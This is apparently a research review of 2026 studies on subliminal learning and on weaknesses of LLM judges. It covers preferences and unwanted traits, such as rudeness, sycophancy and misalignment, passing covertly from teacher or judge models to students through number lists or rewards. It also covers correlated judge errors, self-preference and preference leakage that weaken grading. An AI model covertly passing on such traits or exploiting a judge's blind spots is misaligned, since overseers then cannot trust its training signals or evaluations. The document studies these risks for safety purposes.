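*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student, which starts from the same model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favorite animal.

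How much of the preference the student picks up depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training updated all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training updated only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had attributed the effect to these adapters because it peaked at medium adapter sizes and disappeared with full training. But the peak disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each adapter size, and full training also transferred the preference once the student had 500,000 lists. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect largely disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing, which Feng and colleagues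 don't dispute.

Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters got better at counting letters after training on general answers from a copy trained to count letters.

### Preference labels from a biased judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write all the text, so that the judge contributed only a choice between two answers. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and the researchers scored each list by how much an animal instruction changed the judge's view of it:

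score = log-probability with the animal instruction − log-probability with a neutral instruction

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one. One student trained on these pairs with DPO, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carried the preference, the two students' preferences should have shifted in opposite directions.

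On 50 multiple-choice questions about favorite animals, the first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped student did 82% of the time for cats, 96% for lions, and 52% for pandas, which is about chance. Repeating the whole procedure with the trained students shrank the gap between them for all three animals. The gap grew in a second round only when the students imitated the preferred lists instead, a method that had much smaller effects for cats and lions in the first round.

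These labels differ from ordinary grades because they come from the judge's internal probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues also had the judge state which of two lists better matched its "inner preferences". When these stated choices were the labels and the judge was biased only by its instruction, the first student came out ahead on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The stated choices therefore tended to push the students in the wrong direction. Judges that had acquired the preference through earlier training did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

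### A judge's score as the only reward

Subtracting the neutral score also makes the hidden preference unusually prominent, because it removes what judges with different preferences have in common. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) estimate that this shared part makes up 96 to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their setup. They therefore used the judge's full score as the reward in an ordinary GRPO run.

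The student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers with two decimal places. Any list that contained an animal's name got the lowest reward in its group. The reward for every other valid list was the log-probability the judge assigned it. In the main experiment, the judge was the student's own starting model, which the researchers had instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. Each run lasted 80 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight lists per prompt.

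A student's preferences also drift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge favoring a second animal. For elephants and tigers, let B be the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 test items. Transfer is then:

S = ½ × (change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge)

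In one set of eight pairs, B rose by 0.312 under the elephant judge and by 0.263 under the tiger judge, which gives an S of 0.024. Without the pairing, the tiger judge would have seemed to cause a preference for elephants.

Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 combinations of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six animal pairs. They excluded two combinations because the untrained student followed the format in fewer than half of its lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in 20 such findings should be false. In all 17, the student moved in the judge's direction, and six of the 17 used only numbers. Another combination narrowly missed the 5% threshold but met their looser one of 10%.

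In one of the 18 results, which involved warblers and slugs, the preference wasn't fully hidden, because 13 to 18% of the student's early lists contained words such as "squishy" or "goo". The other 17 results still held.

The effect is small. S averages 0.035 across the 18 combinations, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs between the paired runs by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would favor one name by about 51.7 to 48.3.

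To check the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the part on which the scores differed. When they trained on the average alone, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another. The students still changed about as much overall, so the difference between the judges must have carried the preference.

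### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

1. **Emission.** The preference shows up in the judge's scores. Judges of syllables favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favored larger or smaller ones. Replacing "You love" with "You hate" in the instruction left the number preferences largely intact, so much of this effect comes from mentioning the animal at all.
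2. **Absorption.** The lists that the judge favors are also ones that shift the student's own preference when training reinforces them.
3. **Transfer.** The shifts add up over the 80 steps instead of canceling out.
4. **Behavior.** The change reaches the words that the student would use in an answer.

A covariance connects the first two stages to the third. For each list, let d be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give it, and let k be the amount by which reinforcing the list moves B. With a learning rate of η, the first training step changes S by approximately:

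ΔS ≈ η · Σ d·k

Suppose d is +0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If k is 2 for both, the contributions cancel. If k is 2 for the first and −1 for the second, they add up to 0.3. The preference therefore passes to the student only if the lists that the elephant judge scores higher than the tiger judge does are also the ones that push the student towards elephants.

Emission was present in 45 of the 46 combinations, so absorption is the more informative stage. The researchers measured absorption before training as the correlation between d and k. Absorption, averaged over eight versions of each judge, had a correlation of 0.49 with the eventual transfer across 35 combinations. However, it predicted individual cases poorly. A rule based on absorption was right 57% of the time about whether a combination would show transfer, while always predicting no transfer would have been right 61% of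 the time.

### What reached the students' answers

A shift in a student's probabilities doesn't necessarily change its answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the animal combinations. The share naming the judge's animal rose in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither increase was significant after correction for the 12 tests. Llama's probabilities shifted about three times as much between sloths and lemurs as between warblers and slugs, but only the smaller shift changed its choices. That shift had affected the capitalized singular, the form the student usually used for direct answers.

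The researchers then replaced the animals with traits that developers would not want. One judge's instruction expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge's instruction expressed a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only syllables or numbers. Each of the 12 combinations had 40 pairs of runs, and the table shows the direction of any significant transfer at the last step.

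| Student and text | Rude judge | Harsh judge | Persuasive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syllables | None | None | None |
| Llama, numbers | None | None | With the judge |
| Qwen, syllables | None (with the judge earlier) | With the judge | With the judge |
| Qwen, numbers | Against the judge | With the judge | Against the judge |

The rude and harsh judges also shifted Qwen's answers about its own manner toward their traits. When Qwen had to choose between two descriptions of itself, its probabilities implied that it would pick the judge's trait up to one percentage point more often. In the syllable runs, the persuasive judge made answers matching its trait more probable but did not change the implied choices. In the number runs, the implied choices shifted away from persuasiveness.

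The measures sometimes gave conflicting results. In the number runs with the rude judge, Qwen's preference score moved towards politeness while its answers moved towards rudeness. Kim and Choi call these results a safety risk, but they tested how the students described themselves, not whether the students wrote ruder replies to ordinary requests.

### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi repeated the animal experiment but swapped the judges, so a Qwen model scored the Llama student and a Llama model scored the Qwen student. The judges' scores still reflected their animals in 45 of 46 combinations, but no combination showed significant transfer. That count exaggerates the contrast with the main experiment, because this comparison used eight pairs of runs per combination, while every established result in the main experiment used at least 16. Average transfer over the same runs is a fairer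 comparison. Weighted by precision, it was 0.016 with the student's own model as judge and 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005) with the other family's.

Sharing a model family with the student wasn't enough for transfer either. The researchers took eight combinations that had shown transfer and replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model from the student's family or from the other family. None of the 16 resulting tests showed significant transfer. Each judge favored lists that would have moved its own model's preference, and most of these differed from the lists that would have moved the student's.

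This channel may therefore be a greater risk in self-grading than in grading by an outside frontier model. Using one model as both policy and judge, or having a policy write its own rubrics, reduces dependence on a provider but has this drawback. An outside judge avoids the risk only if the result holds more generally, which experiments with richer signals give reason to doubt.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences passed between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. The effect was much weaker across models when students learned from a teacher's numbers. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median gain in the target animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points across architectures. When the teacher instead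 supplied its probabilities for every next word in the student's own text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. These probabilities include those of the animal names, so they carry far more information than a single score. In one cross-model test, removing the names from the training signal left almost no transfer.

Ordinary text can also carry preferences from one model to another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset, using the same kind of log-probability difference as Magistrali and colleagues. Training on the selected pairs made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned. Because the answers have meaning, this experiment is closer to rubric training than those that used lists of syllables. But the method keeps only the pairs that best fit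 the unwanted trait, whereas a judge in rubric training has to grade whatever the policy writes.

### From likelihoods to rubric verdicts

Neither of the two judge studies used a rubric. When a judge gives only a yes or no on each criterion, a hidden preference can affect the reward only by changing a verdict. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the animal accounted for 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. An effect that small would probably change few verdicts on clear criteria, but more on vague ones. Magistrali and colleagues got weak and inconsistent results from judges' stated choices, which also suggests that much of the signal is lost when a judge has to give an explicit verdict.

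However, transfer may not require the exact scores. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order, transfer didn't detectably change in either of the two combinations they tested. A rubric with many criteria can also rank eight answers, although ties would remove part of the order.

The results may also depend on model size and training length. Kim and Choi's students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and trained for 80 steps, compared with 450 or more in some of the rubric runs described earlier. When Kim and Choi extended one combination to 160 steps at a constant learning rate, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

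## Measurements of shared errors and of grading by several models

To guard against one model's grading errors, a developer can have several models grade each answer and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. In two measurements from 2026, a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent judges, and a panel of ten to only about four. Stronger models also tend to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

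### What a second and third judge add

Suppose that three judges each give a wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err together:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Majority voting among three judges that each err 10% of the time cuts the error rate to 2.8% if their errors are independent. With three identical judges, the rate stays at 10% and the developer pays three times as much as for one.

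Real panels fall somewhere in between. For m judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 1.7.

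The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates, so it doesn't directly give the majority's error rate. For a rough estimate, suppose the three judges always give the same verdict on 60% of criteria and err independently on the rest, which also gives a correlation of 0.6. The majority is then wrong 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% of the time, or about 7.1%. A single judge with a 5% error rate would be more accurate and need only a third of the calls.

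### Measured correlations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) both apply this formula to language models.

| | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 9 | 10, all open-weight |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.206 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 3.51 |
| Limit with any number of similar judges (1/r) | 2.6 | 4.9 |

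The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items. The models seem to share a tendency to choose this label, which no vote among them could correct. Some of the 51 items may have had a wrong reference label.

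Correlations between pairs of the nine judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of judges matters. A panel of three would be worth about 2.3 independent judges if every pair had a correlation of 0.16, but only about 1.4 if every pair had a correlation of 0.60. A developer can measure the correlations between candidate judges on a few hundred answers with known verdicts before choosing a panel.

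Picking judges from different companies is a weaker precaution. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, model family made a clear difference, but the ten judges still provided only as much evidence as 3.36 independent judges would.

Shared errors also make test results look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, treating the 1,000 votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85 at the measured correlation. The margin of error should therefore be about 1.7 times as wide.

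### Whether stronger models err more alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

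Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should agree somewhat more often than chance. Which models agreed most is therefore more informative than whether agreement exceeded chance. The table gives the estimated increase in agreement for each factor, in percentage points, from a regression that includes all the factors.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
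| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, high accuracy therefore mattered about six times as much as coming from the same company. Models with different brand names may also be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

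Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple correction measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

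If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The paper's measure refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is evidence against the explanation that strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where all models fail. Faulty answer keys could still explain part of the trend, because good models that gave the same right answer would be marked wrong together.

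These models are all older than the current frontier models, and they were tested with multiple-choice exams rather than rubrics. But in ImpossibleRubrics, which is more recent, rubric writers from different companies also often failed on the same tasks.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. When nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference solution, they gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between similarity and scores was 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

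According to Kim and colleagues, a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer to a question that it gets wrong itself. Training a policy with such a judge would reward the policy for adopting the judge's mistakes, and a second judge that makes the same mistakes would also score the policy as improved.

### Judges that grade their own family's answers

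A judge is most similar to the policy when both are the same model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models from five families write answers and grade one another's against individual criteria. For two of the benchmarks, programs could determine the right verdict. On one of these, LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass.

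The self-preference ratio uses only criteria that an answer fails. It is the share of these that a judge wrongly passes in its own answers, divided by the share it wrongly passes in answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows the ratio on LiveCodeBench for the largest judge from each family, and the ratio for the same model's answers when all five judges voted.

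| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio, own answers | Ratio, rest of its family | Ratio, own answers, five-judge vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 11.91 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. A judge can have a ratio of 20 without often being wrong, for example by passing 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. When answers were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it fell to zero in the easiest. Its high ratio therefore wasn't simply due to its failures being subtler. On the other benchmark, which tests simple instructions, its ratio was only 1.47 and could have been due to chance.

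Voting helped GPT-5 most but still left a ratio of 4.18, even though four of the five votes came from other model families. The researchers found that judges share some mistakes, which helps explain this. They looked at criteria that every model's answers had failed. The correct verdict on these is always "not met", so agreement above chance means that judges tend to wrongly pass the same criteria. Agreement was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on the instruction benchmark, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

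Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement from voting mainly to the judges' accuracy and less to the use of several model families. Their analysis doesn't settle this, because it predicts the average of the committee members' individual ratios instead of the ratio after a vote. More accurate committees actually had higher averages.

On HealthBench, where a program can't determine the right verdict, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 too high, measured against a vote by models from five families. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalize a fault and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. This matters for medical training because these criteria have to catch the most serious failures.

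Self-preference in this experiment means that the grader passes criteria that the answer fails, so it benefits the faulty answers in a group more than the sound ones. A uniform bonus for one policy would cancel out under GRPO, but this uneven bonus narrows the score gap that training depends on. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, although they didn't train any policies.

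### Judges that grade a related model's students

A judge can also favor a policy from another family if the policy learned from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The three teacher models then compared the students' answers.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score averages this excess over both students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%.

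| Relationship between the judge and the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained from the judge wrote them | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between the student's own answers | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to rubric training because the student writes the answers and receives only judgments. The lower score in that row suggests that a policy picks up less of a judge's preferences from verdicts than from imitating the judge's text. But the experiment used DPO on one round of comparisons, and a long GRPO run could have a larger effect.

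The score was close to zero, at −0.1%, when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score measures only differences between judges, so this could mean either that neither teacher favored its student or that they had the same preferences and favored both students equally. A developer who saw two judges with the same preferences agree might wrongly conclude that they were unbiased.

The models did about as well as random guessing at recognizing their own students' answers, so asking a judge about its connection to a policy is unlikely to help. Style and formatting accounted for part of the preference. In a later test with GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model, rewriting the answers in a neutral style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weaker on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, than on the writing tasks for which developers most need rubrics.

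### When one family fills several roles

These results come from separate experiments, but a single project can combine their conditions. One company's models might write the example answers and the rubrics, grade the training run, and evaluate the finished policy.

| Roles filled by one family | Likely result | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge | The judge passes more of the policy's failures | Family ratios of 1.04 to 11.91 on code (Pombal and colleagues) |
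| Author of example answers and final evaluator | The evaluator overrates the policy's style | Leakage of 2.8 to 23.6% (Li and colleagues) |
| Training judge and final evaluator | The evaluation confirms habits that only this family likes | Leakage of 5.2% when one model did both (Li and colleagues) |
| Rubric writer and judge | The judge doesn't notice what the rubric omits | No direct measurement |

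Changing only the final evaluator is the cheapest improvement, because evaluation takes far fewer model calls than training. It could reveal a problem with the policy before release, though it wouldn't fix it. For part of the test, the evaluator should also grade without the training rubric, since any judge that follows an incomplete rubric will miss what the rubric leaves out.

Even models from three companies may not grade independently. Each model in Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel agreed with the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Each had a macro-F1 score of about 80 against human experts' verdicts on other answers. Requiring all three to reject a criterion did no better, scoring 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

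The two sets of figures use different measures and different answers, so the gap between them isn't an estimate of shared error. Human experts also disagree with one another about as much as the models disagreed with them, which limits how high any score could go. But the panel's near-unanimity isn't evidence that it was right 95% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule out mistakes common to the panel and the training judges. Their exploitation rate would count such mistakes as real improvements.

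Using a panel also changes how the developer depends on access to models. If each of three services is available 99% of the time and outages are independent, all three are available 97% of the time, and at least two are available 99.97% of the time. A panel is therefore less vulnerable to outages than a single judge if it can continue with two members, but more vulnerable if it needs all three. Continuing with two also changes the grading standard during training, so the same judges should grade all answers to a given prompt.

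### Different criteria with the same omissions

Rubric writers can disagree about what to include and still miss the same things. Suppose that 20 criteria would matter for a medical question, and that two models never propose the same four of them. Each model picks eight of the other 16, and four of their choices coincide. Together they propose 12 different criteria and agree on only a third of them, which makes them look quite independent. But adding more models that miss the same four criteria would never supply them.

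Finding such a gap requires a source other than the models' rubrics, such as the physicians' rubrics in Skalnes and colleagues' editing experiment or a bad answer that gets full marks. Comparing the models' rubrics with each other shows only what the models wrote down.

Models can also share a tendency to write vague rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models without examples typically wrote generic, under-specified rubrics that matched human ones only moderately. Two models might choose different generic criteria, such as "explains the risks" and "gives clear advice", and both omit the specific risk that matters. Giving a model relevant human-written rubrics as examples improved coverage and reduced both missed and invented criteria, though it also produced more overlapping criteria. The human-written rubrics supply information that a second model of the same kind might not have.

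### What merging several writers' rubrics can catch

Merging rubrics differs from voting on verdicts because a rubric can be wrong by omission or addition. Suppose each of three writers has a 30% chance of omitting a particular necessary criterion and a 10% chance of adding a particular mistaken one, all independently.

| Rule for the merged rubric | Necessary criterion missing | Mistaken criterion included |
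|---|---|---|
| Use one writer | 30% | 10% |
| Keep anything that any writer proposes | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Keep only what at least two writers propose | 21.6% | 2.8% |

Keeping everything that any writer includes nearly eliminates omissions but almost triples the chance of including the mistake. Requiring two votes lowers both risks, but omissions are still much more common than when everything is kept, at 21.6%. If the writers all make the same omissions and additions, every row returns to a 30% chance of an omission and a 10% chance of including the mistake.

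Writers phrase the same idea differently, so RubricHub uses a model to decide which criteria match and which of two conflicting ones to keep. This can bring back the reliance on one model's judgment that the extra writers were meant to remove. If two drafts include a warning against a drug combination and the merging model wrongly classifies the combination as safe, it may delete the warning as an error. It can also make a precise criterion less precise by combining it with a vague one. Keeping the original drafts and recording who wrote each criterion would let a developer check what the merging model dropped, and a second model could merge a sample of the same drafts for comparison.

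The closest test of rubrics written by several models against rubrics written by one is in RubricHub, where Li and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and trained a policy on each version.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With writing principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models, merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
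| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Giving a single writer better instructions and a reference answer added about twice as much as merging did, without needing another company's model.

The merged version used more drafts as well as more suppliers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several suppliers. Three drafts from GPT-5.1 alone might have produced the same gain. A fair test would merge three drafts from one model and, separately, one draft from each of three companies' models, with the same merging model and rubrics of similar length. It would then record which expert criteria each merged rubric missed, since a higher benchmark score could come from better coverage of things the drafting models already knew.

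Another of their comparisons changed even more variables at once. Training on RaR's medical questions with rubrics rewritten by the RubricHub method raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics came from newer models and included the harder criteria, so the number of models writing them may have contributed little to the improvement.
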